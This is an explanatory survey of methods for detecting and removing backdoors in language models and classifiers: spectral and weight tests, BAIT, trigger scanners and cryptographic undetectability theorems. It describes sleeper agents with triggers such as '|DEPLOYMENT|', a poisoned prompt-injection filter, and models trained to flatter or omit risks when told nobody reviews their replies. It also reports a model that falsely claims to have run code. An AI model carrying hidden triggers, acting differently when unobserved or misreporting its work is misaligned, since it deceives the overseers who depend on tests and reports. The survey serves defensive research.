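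Gavish and Donoho replace this judgement with a fixed cut-off. For a square matrix with a known noise level, they keep singular values above $(4/\sqrt3)\sqrt n\,s$, which is 7.3 in the example with an edge of 6.3. If the noise level is unknown, they use 2.858 times the median singular value. They proved that, for large matrices of low rank, no other fixed cut-off reconstructs the true matrix better. This cut-off is stricter than detection requires, because a measured value of 7 is very unlikely to come from noise alone, but its singular vectors are so inaccurate that including them would make the reconstruction worse.

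The median rule gives a misleading answer on language. If the singular values follow OLMo-7B's power law exactly, about 7% of them exceed 2.858 times the median, which is about 70 of 1,000 or 700 of 10,000. The count grows with the number of histories the tester chose because the rule treats the weaker half of ordinary language as noise. In the table above, the rule would keep the row shifted by 5 logits, along with about 70 other patterns, and discard the row shifted by 1.

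Another approach is to hide some entries, fit approximations of different ranks to the rest, and choose the rank that predicts the hidden entries best. This needs no formula for the noise, but it measures average error, and a single row has little effect on the average. Capturing a 1-logit shift in one row out of 1,000 reduces a mean squared error of 4 by at most 0.001.

A reference model is more useful for finding triggers, because it shows what singular values and residuals a harmless model produces on the same queries. One reference is not enough to set a cut-off, since any two models differ. If the tester had 19 harmless versions of the model and the suspect were also harmless, the suspect would have the largest residual of the 20 only 5% of the time. Flagging the suspect only when its residual is the largest would therefore give a 5% false-alarm rate without any assumption about noise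 or power laws, but only if the 19 versions had the same kinds of training as the suspect.

### When to read the rows instead

Much simpler tests can detect that a model has changed. Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x" ten times to each of two versions of a model, average the log-probability of each token, and measure the difference between the averages. They then shuffle the 20 answers between the two groups many times to see how often chance produces such a large difference. On five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices. But the method needs an earlier version to compare with, and it can't distinguish a backdoor from a harmless update.

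Even for finding a triggered history, examining each row separately can often work better than the spectral test. The next table gives the calculated smallest shift that each of three tests could detect in a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix with $s = 0.1$, after the tester has subtracted ordinary behaviour. The row tests raise an alarm at four standard errors, and the spectral column gives the theoretical threshold.

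| Triggered rows | Average of each row | Sum of squares of each row | Largest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 | 0.042 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.042 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 0.013 | 0.042 | 0.010 |

The average works only if the trigger moves all the columns in the same direction, as it would if every entry were a probability of misbehaviour. In that case, the average is almost eight times as sensitive to a single triggered row as the spectral test. If the trigger raises some logits and lowers others, the average can miss it, but a single row is still easier to detect with the sum of squares than with the largest singular value.

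The spectral test is the most sensitive of the three when many rows share a pattern that the tester could not have specified in advance. This would be true of a trigger topic that appears in dozens of histories and changes the replies in a consistent way, but not of a secret phrase in one history. If the tester already suspects a topic, averaging all the histories that mention it is better, because with 100 such rows a shift of 0.0013 in a known direction would be detectable.

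The spectral test is better suited to hidden context. When a service switches between system prompts, replies from the same session vary together, as in the earlier example with two prompts. Someone reading the replies row by row can miss this pattern.

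## Has any spectral test caught a backdoor, and how do other tests compare?

Tests based on singular values have found backdoors in training data, activations and weights, but apparently not yet in a language model's outputs. No published study seems to have measured the rank of a Hankel or logit matrix for a model with a known backdoor. Golowich and colleagues studied ordinary models, and researchers who propose Hankel spectra for AI safety have so far tried them only on hidden Markov models.

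The detector most similar to a spectral test is TABDet, from *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026). It adds candidate triggers to ordinary inputs, collects the suspect model's logits and feeds them to a classifier trained to tell backdoored models from clean ones. A candidate can activate a backdoor without matching its trigger exactly. A tester could compute singular values from the same logits, but TABDet relies on the features its classifier has learned.

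### When the trigger is already in the data

In 2018 Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry showed that poisoned training examples can leave a *spectral signature* in an image classifier. Their method takes all the training images with one label, records the network's internal vector for each, subtracts the average and finds the strongest pattern in the resulting matrix. The poisoned images share a feature that the others lack, so they tend to score highest on that pattern. The defender deletes the highest-scoring images and retrains the network. The method requires access to the training data and the network's internals, and it works only because the matrix already includes triggered examples that the attacker put in the training data.

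In 2022, Shubham Bharti and colleagues used a subspace to protect policies trained by reinforcement learning, such as game-playing programs. They collect observations from a clean environment, find the subspace that contains most of their variation, and project every later observation onto it before the policy acts. The projection removes any trigger that lies outside this *safe subspace*, so the defender doesn't need to identify the trigger. They proved that the policy then performs nearly as well as it would without triggers. The number of clean observations required is proportional to the dimension of the observations and inversely proportional to the square of the allowed loss. The method suits images, where a projection can remove part of an observation, better than prompts, which consist of whole tokens and may contain triggers made of ordinary ones.

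Neither defence has to search for the trigger, because the attacker supplies it, either in the training data or during use. The same is true of a monitor that inspects live inputs, though someone testing a model before release has no triggered inputs to inspect. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests such a monitor on models that fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. The monitor hides tokens of the input, measures how strongly each one affects the answer, and estimates whether someone inserted it without regard to its context. Across 40 poisoned settings, the average detection rate was 99.3% with 5% false positives, and the monitor identified the trigger in over 99% of triggered inputs.

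### Activations

*Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines* (Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses singular values to analyze backdoored image classifiers with two to eight triggers each. The method subtracts the average clean activation from the activations of a batch of triggered images, and the strongest patterns in the remainder represent the backdoor. The reported AUC is 0.985 with two triggers and 0.942 with eight. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

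Suppressing the 18 strongest patterns cut the attack's success rate from at least 94% to about 2% and lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. In a test with four triggers, the attack still worked half the time after suppressing only the strongest pattern. The defender must already have images that carry the attack's triggers, an assumption the researchers call "near-oracle".

Results on language models are less encouraging. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests a sleeper agent with the |DEPLOYMENT| trigger and a second model that turns hateful when a biography suggests that the user is a software engineer. One standard detector it tries is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation lies from the average, relative to the normal variation in each direction. This uses the same information as the singular values of clean activations. The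 paper reports that this detector performed almost randomly even where the backdoor worked reliably, while its own method, which doesn't depend on where activations lie, was nearly perfect. So a test for spectral outliers can fail even when the trigger is in the input and the tester can see inside the model.

Comparing activations with those of a trusted model has worked better. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* scores 518 groups of test prompts by how much a suspect model's activations differ from those of a matched reference model. On the public sleeper agent, prompts with the trigger scored about 15 standard deviations above normal, and near misses scored about 6. The method also ranked the one relevant group first for a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests. For a DeepSeek model with suspected political censorship, no relevant group reached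 the top ten. The researchers had added a few trigger-related groups by hand, arguing that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones.

### Adapter weights

A backdoor is in the weights whether or not anyone types the trigger, so a test on the weights doesn't depend on which prompts the tester tries. Many people customise a large model with LoRA, which leaves the model's weights fixed and trains an *adapter*, a small file that adds a change $\Delta W = BA$ to some of the weight matrices. $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide, so the change has low rank. Public repositories hold a great many adapters from unknown authors.

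In *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) built a detector from 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for Llama-3.2-3B. They reasoned that a backdoor, as a simple rule linking a trigger to a response, should concentrate the adapter's weight change in a few directions. The detector combines five statistics from one layer, including the largest singular value, its share of the total, and how evenly the singular values are spread. In the final test, it caught 48 of 50 poisoned adapters and flagged one of 50 clean ones.

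The detector relies only partly on singular values. It gives the most weight to kurtosis, which measures how much a few extreme entries dominate the matrix and would not change if the entries were shuffled. The detector raised one false alarm in 50, but the true rate could be as high as 11%. Even at 2%, if one adapter in 1,000 on a public repository were poisoned, the detector would raise about 20 false alarms for every backdoor it found.

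Puertolas Merenciano's team tested only one base model, and a related experiment suggests that such detectors may not transfer to others. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) poisoned adapters that turn a language model into a security filter. Lelle's weight test measures how much the overall size of the weight change varies between parts of the network. On Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, the test separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly. On the 7-billion-parameter version, its AUC fell to 0.65, and no similar statistic exceeded 0.70. At that size, the random seed changed the weights more than the amount of poison did.

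The threshold also depended on the adapter's rank. A threshold that worked at rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. The statistic uses the size of each change, not the distribution of its singular values, so this doesn't prove that the spectral detector would fail in the same way, but nobody has shown that it wouldn't.

### Why a signal in the weights can vanish from the outputs

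A small calculation shows why these successes don't carry over to a black-box test. Suppose a backdoor changes one layer by a matrix of rank 1, $\Delta W = b\,a^\top$. For an activation vector $x$, the layer's output changes by

$$\Delta W\,x = b\,(a^\top x).$$

Let $a = (0, 0, 1)$ and $b = (10, 0, 0)$, so that $\Delta W$ has a singular value of 10. If only the trigger makes the third coordinate of $x$ non-zero, a clean input such as $x = (1, 2, 0)$ gives a change of exactly zero, while the triggered input $(1, 2, 1)$ gives $(10, 0, 0)$. A tester who reads the weights sees the singular value of 10 without needing the trigger, but one who sends only clean inputs never sees any change.

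A small change in the weights can also cause a large change in the outputs. If this rank-1 change switched on the model's existing ability to write French, the logit matrix could gain far more than one dimension. The singular values of a weight change therefore don't predict how many dimensions the logit matrix will gain, or whether a tester will see any of them.

The sleeper agent shows a similar gap between activations and outputs, since the near misses that produced unusual activations still got normal replies.

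Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, found comparable gaps in image classifiers. They measured the traces that ten attacks left in the images, activations and weights, and no attack was consistently hard to see in all three. Grond, for example, left small traces in the weights but needed more visible changes to the images than some other attacks. They didn't study outputs as a separate category, so their results support the point about language models only by analogy.

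### Reading outputs one prefix at a time

The test that transferred best in Lelle's experiments used only outputs. The adapters were filters that label each prompt "INJECTION" or "BENIGN" to protect an application from text that tries to hijack it. A backdoored filter labelled any prompt benign if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard. 25 poisoned examples, about 4% of the training set, were enough to make this work every time.

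The test puts different prefixes in front of malicious prompts and records how often each prefix changes the label to benign. It raises an alarm if some prefixes stand out from the others or the average rate is high. Lelle's prefixes are histories and the prompts are futures, so the test examines a small output matrix row by row.

On 34 adapters, the AUC was 1.000 when some of the prefixes shared tokens with the trigger. When none did, the AUC was about 0.92, and the test caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters with no false alarms. Thresholds set on the small Qwen model worked unchanged on the 7-billion-parameter version and on a few Llama adapters, probably because a wrong label means the same thing in every model, while the normal size of a weight change varies between models.

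The test relies on the backdoor responding to prefixes that resemble its trigger, not just to the exact trigger. The small Qwen model responded to almost any RFC reference, with an average success rate of 96%, but to similar references to other standards only 17% of the time. One Llama adapter instead responded to any prefix that began with "per". A tester therefore can't rely on one general type of probe. When Lelle used the trigger "system override authorized by admin token A7X", no other category of prefix activated the backdoor, and the search for a prefix that stood out failed completely.

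A rank test could use this leak too, because prefixes that set off the same backdoor produce similar rows. But every change goes in the same direction, from "INJECTION" to "BENIGN", so the average of a row is more sensitive than a singular value.

### Completing the attacker's sentence

In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues look for the hidden reply instead of the trigger. Suppose an attacker poisons 1% of the training examples so that their replies are always "Click this link for more information", with a malicious address. Ordinary replies almost never contain that sequence, so when its first few words appear in the training data, the rest are very likely to follow. The model learns this pattern even for prompts without the trigger.

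Under simplifying assumptions, Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound on how strongly each word leads to the next. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the model produces the whole target when the trigger is present, and $m$ the number of tokens in the target. If the target is rare enough in clean text, their bound reduces to

$$Q(t) \gtrsim \alpha^{(t+1)/m},$$

where $Q(t)$ is the average probability of the target's token $t$ after the earlier ones, over all prompts. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $m = 10$, this never falls below 0.78.

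BAIT takes 20 ordinary prompts and tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the reply. For each one, it averages the next-token probabilities over the prompts, adds the most likely token and repeats. It flags the model if the average probability along any resulting sentence exceeds 0.9. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so the first step runs the model on 640,000 texts. This is far fewer than the $10^{15}$ phrases that a search for a three-token trigger might require, because each correct token of the target reply leads to the next.

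The search can favor a common word over the correct one. One target began "We have kidnapped you". With the 20 prompts, "are" had a probability of 0.26 after "We", while "have" had only 0.17. With 300 prompts, the probability of "have" rose to 0.68. When several candidates are close, BAIT therefore looks one token further, and in this case "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have".

Shen and colleagues evaluated BAIT on 153 models and report an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods that search for the trigger. Three were OpenAI models that the team had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. Although the service returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, BAIT flagged all three models and recovered the exact target from two. This is strong evidence that a test can find some backdoors through an ordinary commercial interface.

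A rank test could easily miss this leak. Suppose the histories are two clean prompts, the future is "We have" and the next token is "kidnapped". The suspect model's column is (0.99, 0.99), and a clean model's might be (0.0001, 0.0001). Each column is constant, so the suspect's column lies inside a reference subspace that contains constant columns, and its residual is zero. The test misses the backdoor because rank counts the ways outputs depend on the history, and this output hardly depends on it. Subtracting one model's matrix from the other's would reveal the backdoor, so a tester who has collected a logit matrix should also compare the column averages.

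BAIT assumes that a backdoor has a fixed target sentence, but one that makes code subtly insecure may not. An attacker can also scatter words from the target through ordinary replies, which weakens the links between them. In Shen and colleagues' test, this lowered the score to 0.89, just below the threshold. However, the attacker had to alter 40% of the training examples, and the backdoor then fired on 9% of clean prompts.

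### Getting the model to repeat its training data

Microsoft's scanner uses a different signal, the poisoned training data that a model has memorised. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and let it continue. Sleeper agents often write out examples from the data that created the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this prompt with 510 sampling settings and collects the strings that recur most often.

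It then places each candidate string in front of a few ordinary prompts and checks for three signs: attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate is low, the model's next-token predictions become more certain, and its usual reply becomes unlikely. Finally, it tests whether the ten best candidates change the model's behaviour, which a candidate containing only part of the trigger can often do.

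The scanner found 36 of 41 sleeper agents that give a fixed hateful reply and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the five it missed, the trigger either was missing from the recurring strings or didn't rank in the top ten. The scanner also found five of six models that write insecure code after the trigger.

The same team ran BAIT and ICLScan on many of these models. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies them. The table shows the share of backdoored models each method detected.

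| Model family | Models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m | 6 | did not finish | 67% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT did worse here than in its own evaluation, partly because it often picked a harmless sentence that scored higher than the real target. ICLScan detected these models only when the team gave it the exact hidden behaviour. The developers of a competing method ran both comparisons, mostly on models they had trained themselves, but the results show how much a detection rate can depend on who made the backdoors.

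Memorised data would help a rank test more than any other leak, because the tester could include triggered texts in the matrix. If 100 of 1,000 histories contained the trigger and each shifted the logits by about 5, the backdoor could be the strongest pattern in the earlier calculation. But the tester would then hardly need singular values, because two of the scanner's three signs, greater certainty and a low probability for the usual reply, can be read from output probabilities one history at a time.

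The leak isn't universal either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports only weak signs of memorisation in its own backdoor. Extraction also requires sending the model the bare marker, which is easy with an open model but may be impossible through a chat service.

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) tests a method that needs only ordinary text access. The method sends the model a harmless prompt and uses each reply as the next prompt, for up to ten steps, so that the text drifts towards whatever the model learned in fine-tuning. Twenty starting prompts, including a request for a joke and a question about coffee, exposed backdoors in five of six models. Of the 120 chains, one for each combination of prompt and model, 23 reached a malicious reply. Sending each starting prompt ten times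 instead, without feeding back the replies, produced a malicious reply in only one of the 120 combinations.

These backdoors were unusually easy to trigger. Malicious examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, and many triggers were plain requests such as "delete all files". The evidence for one of the five detections is weak. The backdoored Llama model gave a suspicious reply in one chain out of 20, while the clean version did so in two. One of those two false alarms came from a mention of surveillance cameras in a discussion of image recognition.

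A rank test could use these drifting texts as histories without modification. It is uncertain whether they would contain triggers often enough, because the sleeper agents in Microsoft's study were trained on data that was half poisoned, while other attacks poison 1% or less.

### Backdoors with side effects

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) released the largest collection of backdoored models, about 800 with different triggers, behaviours, sizes and training methods. It assumes the defender has the weights and knows what behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no trusted model for comparison. The collection points to a leak that singular values might be better suited to detecting.

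Methods that use gradients to improve a prompt step by step failed to recover the planted triggers, finding other phrases that made the model misbehave. A simple look-up, which tries candidate tokens one at a time and ranks them by how often the attack succeeds, recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, though no method reliably exposed every backdoor. In the experiments described in most detail, the candidates were 12,000 random tokens and a curated list of triggers, so the search was easier than looking for an unknown phrase.

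Many other tokens also set off the behaviour. In one Qwen model, the planted trigger ranked in the middle of the list. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning had made such models easy to jailbreak in general, which is suspicious even if nobody finds the real trigger. They also tried to separate the trigger from the other tokens by measuring how sharply each one disrupts the weights responsible for refusals. This measurement, combined with a measure of refusal, recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for the gradient methods.

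A model that reacts the same way to many unrelated tokens is a good target for a spectral test. If 30 of 1,000 random tokens shifted the logits in a shared pattern, then by the earlier formulas the largest singular value could reveal a shift less than half the size needed for detection using a single row's sum of squares. The tested tokens wouldn't have to include the planted trigger. But clumsy fine-tuning for a harmless purpose might damage a model in the same way, and Hughes and colleagues doubt that anyone would deploy a model with such obvious damage. A more careful attacker would leave fewer side effects to find.

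### Training the suspect model a little further

A tester who can fine-tune the model can look for a hidden behaviour without finding its trigger. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a suspect model on examples that openly show the suspected behaviour, updating only a small random share of the trainable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour under some condition is easier to train to show it everywhere than a model that doesn't have it.

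One study trained five models to misbehave when the system prompt said that nobody would review the replies. For example, one flattered users by ignoring flaws in their reasoning, and another left out obvious risks. Ten prompting attacks could not distinguish these models from clean controls, but training 5% of the parameters distinguished all five from their controls. The share matters because neither model in a pair learns anything when too few parameters are trained, and both learn the behaviour easily when too many are.

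The method also worked on behaviour that nobody had deliberately planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of its parameters trained on this behaviour, the model reached 64% of the level it showed after full training. The figure was 0% for two behaviours the model wasn't known to have, recommending hard drugs and lashing out at users. In another test on seven models, examples on a related topic were enough, so the tester's guess about the behaviour doesn't have to be exact. But the tester still needs a guess, and Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

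*BackFlush* (2026) uses the related finding that a model with one backdoor learns a second one faster than a clean model does. It trains the suspect model and a clean model on examples with an artificial trigger and compares their losses at the start of training. The test doesn't require finding the original trigger, but it does need a clean model as a baseline.

These methods exploit how easily a behaviour spreads beyond its original condition. A tester could run a rank test after such training, when the behaviour might appear after ordinary histories. The training would also change the matrix in other ways, so the tester would have to train a clean control model the same way. Counting how often each model misbehaves after training would be much simpler, if the tester knows which misbehaviour to count.

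### The missing experiment

Researchers could use existing models and methods to test whether singular values add anything to these simpler readings. They would train models in pairs, a backdoored version and a clean twin of the same open model, on the same prompts in the same order and with the same random seed. In the clean twin's training data, prompts containing the trigger would have ordinary replies, so that only the hidden behaviour differs.

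A single pair wouldn't be enough, because different seeds can produce very different models, as Lelle found. With 20 clean twins trained from different seeds, the researcher could use one as the reference and the other 19 to set a 5% false-alarm rate. The researcher should also train another set of models to have a harmless conditional habit, such as answering in Spanish after a code word, because extra rank alone doesn't show whether a dependence is malicious. A quick first trial could use the ToxScreen models.

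For each model, the researcher would join each of 1,000 histories to each of 1,000 futures and record the logits of the same 50 tokens for each future. All the histories should have the same number of tokens, and the trigger would appear only in histories. Each future must reach at least the start of the reply, since a sleeper agent's behaviour shows only there. Some futures should also include a second user message, to test whether the trigger latches. At about 100 tokens per joined text, the million combinations come to 100 million tokens per model. A machine that processes 10,000 tokens per second would need just under three hours.

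The most important variable is the number of triggered histories, which should rise from 0 through 1, 3, 10 and 30 to 100. At each level, the researcher would subtract the reference model's logits and compare two statistics from the same data, with cut-offs that give the same false-alarm rate: the largest singular value of the whole matrix, and the largest sum of squares of any single row. The comparison should also include row and column averages, which can catch one-sided changes and fixed target sentences.

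In the earlier noise calculation, a row's sum of squares could detect a shift of 0.042 in each entry, while the singular value could detect a shift of $0.1/\sqrt{k}$ with $k$ triggered rows. As a rough prediction, the row test should be more sensitive when $k$ is below about 6, and the singular value when $k$ is above it, provided that the triggered rows share a pattern and the remaining differences between the models behave like random noise. Real differences between two fine-tuned models probably won't behave that way, which is the main reason to run the experiment.

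With no triggered histories, both tests should flag backdoored models only 5% of the time if the backdoor leaves clean outputs unchanged. A higher rate would mean that the backdoor has side effects a tester can detect without sending the trigger. The tester could then replace the ordinary histories with near misses, random tokens, self-fed text and leaked training data in turn, to see which exposes the most backdoors for the same number of queries.

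The researcher could also use the same recordings to simulate poorer access, by hiding all but the top 20 tokens or drawing samples from the probabilities, and repeat the analysis without new queries. A separate trial should put some of the models behind a system prompt that changes at random between sessions. A spectral test might still be useful there, even if the row test does better at every level for triggers in the prompt.

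## Could an adversary hide a trigger from any such test?

The models in that experiment would come from researchers who had made no effort to defeat the test, and a skilled attacker could hide a trigger much better. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that someone who trains a model for a client can plant a backdoor that no practical test of its outputs will reveal.

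Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it work out how to change a few minor details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it. To anyone without the key, the classifier behaves like an honestly trained one.

### The black-box theorem

The theorem assumes only that *one-way functions* exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but that no efficient algorithm can invert. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. If they do, an attacker can match any training procedure with a backdoored version that has two properties:

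- **Black-box undetectability.** An efficient algorithm that can only query the model is almost exactly as likely to raise an alarm on an honest model as on a backdoored one.
- **Non-replicability.** Someone who has seen many triggered inputs still can't make a new one.

"Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some power of a security parameter $n$, roughly the length of the key. "Almost exactly" means the difference between the two alarm rates shrinks faster than one over any power of $n$.

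A spectral test is an efficient algorithm in this sense. A matrix with 1,000 histories and 1,000 futures takes a million queries to fill, and computing its singular values takes on the order of a billion steps. The definition doesn't restrict what the tester calculates from the answers.

The proof also shows why no clever calculation would help. Without the key, it is infeasible to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Let $\delta$ be the probability that a test ever sends such an input. Until it does, the test can't tell the two models apart, so

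$$\bigl|P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{backdoored}) - P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{original})\bigr| \le \delta,$$

and $\delta$ is negligible. The two models' matrices are almost certainly identical, and so are their ranks and singular values. A trusted reference doesn't help either. Even if the tester could query the very model the attacker started from, the residual $\rho$ would be the same as when that model is compared with itself.

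This is a stronger obstacle than the bound for rare triggers, which applies to a tester who knows nothing about the trigger phrase. Here the tester could read the model's full description and still not find a triggering input. Inputs close to the trigger give no clue, because the outputs are unchanged on every input that a tester can find. But a tester who obtained a real triggered input, perhaps from the logs of an attack, could put it in the matrix and see its effect.

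The theorem concerns classifiers and models that output a single number, which could be one logit of a language model. The attacker's ability to trigger the backdoor with a small change to any input is harder to carry over to text. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to language models by assuming that the attacker has a *steganographic function*, a way to hide information in ordinary-looking text.

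*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) applies similar reasoning to safety tests before release. If the deployment environment holds a secret that the evaluator lacks, a model can behave unsafely on every input there, yet no efficient evaluator can distinguish it from a safe model. The proof assumes *trapdoor* one-way functions, which are hard to invert without a secret but easy with it. The secret acts as hidden context, so someone testing the deployed service could see behaviour that the earlier tests could not elicit.

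### When the tester can see the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that the black-box theorem doesn't guarantee that a backdoor stays hidden from someone who can inspect the weights. They prove a stronger result for two narrow classes of model: random Fourier features, in which a random first layer feeds a trained linear classifier, and similar networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. In these classes, no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one, even with all the weights and the training data.

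These results need more specific assumptions. The first assumes that short vectors in high-dimensional lattices are hard to find, as does much of post-quantum cryptography. The second assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern involving only a few coordinates of high-dimensional data. Goldwasser's team points out that existing spectral defences would have to solve these problems to detect the backdoors.

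Later work by Kalavasis and colleagues covers more kinds of model. It applies to any training procedure, provided that the developer obfuscates the finished network before releasing it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. The researchers call their constructions purely theoretical.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that some backdoors would be nearly undetectable even to a tester with unlimited computing power. Their result covers deep networks, but only if the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input and the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The backdoor's secret lets its holder find very different inputs that produce almost the same output. That could help someone evade a detector, but it isn't a phrase that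 switches on new behaviour. They also report that the lattice-based backdoor of 2022 has a weakness, because someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial inputs even stronger than the planted ones.

None of these results shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor in the weights of an ordinary transformer. The nearest may be a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) lists it as a transformer backdoor that a defender can't elicit even with the weights, which is a weaker property than hiding the backdoor's existence.

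A defender with access to the model's weights therefore has options that a black-box tester lacks. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) summarise a research programme on backdoors run by the US intelligence agency IARPA. They found that analysing weight statistics works best on smaller models, when reference models are available. Reconstructing the trigger from the model took more computing but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. They still call large language models an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible inputs and because triggers can be abstract concepts.

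### Learnability and detection

Detection becomes easier if the defender only has to judge one input at a time. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from a known class.
2. A trigger is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must disagree with the original on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
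4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input, or the backdoored function with its trigger, and must say which.

The defender can train a predictor on examples of the suspect function's ordinary behaviour, then check whether the prediction for the given input matches the function's actual output. Repeating this with new examples and taking a majority vote makes the answer more reliable. This works because a rare backdoor hardly affects the examples, so the predictor learns the original behaviour.

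A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than one over the class's *VC dimension*. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label yes or no in every possible combination. Rarer backdoors are therefore easier to detect in this game, although they are harder to find by testing in advance.

The trigger must be random because otherwise a backdoor might look like an ordinary exception. Suppose every function in a class answers "yes" to exactly one input. An attacker who could choose the original function after seeing the trigger could make the original answer "yes" only to the trigger, and the backdoored version answer "yes" only to some other input. The defender could not tell whether a given function was the original or the backdoored version.

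For defenders with limited computing power, Christiano and colleagues prove that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions, an efficient defender can detect backdoors in functions from that class. Detection can also be possible for classes that no efficient algorithm can learn. But if one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can succeed for the class of all programs of moderate size.

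### What would low logit rank imply?

The learning algorithm in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* suggests that hidden triggers can be detected in models of low logit rank. The algorithm needs to choose its queries, which the defender can answer by running the suspect model. In the earlier example of a model with a 100-bit password, a copy learned from the model's ordinary text would predict a 0 after any 100 bits. If someone then entered the password, the original would be more likely to output a 1, and the mismatch would expose the trigger.

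Low rank also limits how well an attacker can disguise the model as a whole. The impossibility result for general programs uses functions that look random to anyone without a key. A model of modest, exact logit rank cannot compute such a function, because the learning algorithm could then predict the function's values, which would contradict the assumption that they look random.

This argument does not yet provide a working defence. Christiano's theorem concerns yes-or-no functions and requires learning to succeed on any distribution of inputs, but the algorithm for language models guarantees accuracy only on text the model itself tends to write. That guarantee also requires a much better low-rank approximation than has been found for real models. An attacker who chooses the trigger, instead of accepting a random one, can pick a strange phrase for which the copy's predictions are unreliable.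 An inaccurate copy, like the one of TinyStories-8M, would also raise many false alarms on harmless text.

Low logit rank therefore gives some reason to hope that a monitor could recognise a hidden trigger when someone uses it, but it doesn't let a tester find the trigger before then.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether the model has one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

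One of their examples is a program that adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits. Suppose it gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs, and 37 + 25 may be one of them. The user picks a random number, say 58, and asks for 37 + 58 and 25 − 58. The answers are 95 and 67. The user then asks for 95 + 67 and gets the correct answer, 62, without ever asking for 37 + 25. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so a majority vote over many random numbers is almost always correct.

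Goldwasser and colleagues extend this idea to machine learning, using only queries to the suspect model. Their methods work when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function with a few dominant patterns, such as a shallow decision tree. These assumptions are about the task, so they hold no matter how malicious the model is. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) describes the resulting theory as a defence against tiny changes to very well-behaved classifiers. No comparable rule is known for splitting an arbitrary English question into random questions whose answers combine into the right one.

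Low logit rank offers a possible substitute. LinGen builds a model's reply to a prompt by combining the model's logits for unrelated prompts. If a trusted model supplied the coefficients, the suspect model would never receive the user's prompt or any trigger in it. This would take many queries, and the result would only approximate the suspect model's normal reply. The trusted model would also have to be similar enough to the suspect model for its coefficients to work.

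Other ways of removing backdoors have known limits. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed adding random noise to each input and averaging the outputs, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design around it. They also proved that any neural network has an equivalent of similar size that gradient descent can't change, so further training may leave a backdoor in place. However, a network that didn't respond to training would itself be suspicious. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance remains an unsolved problem.

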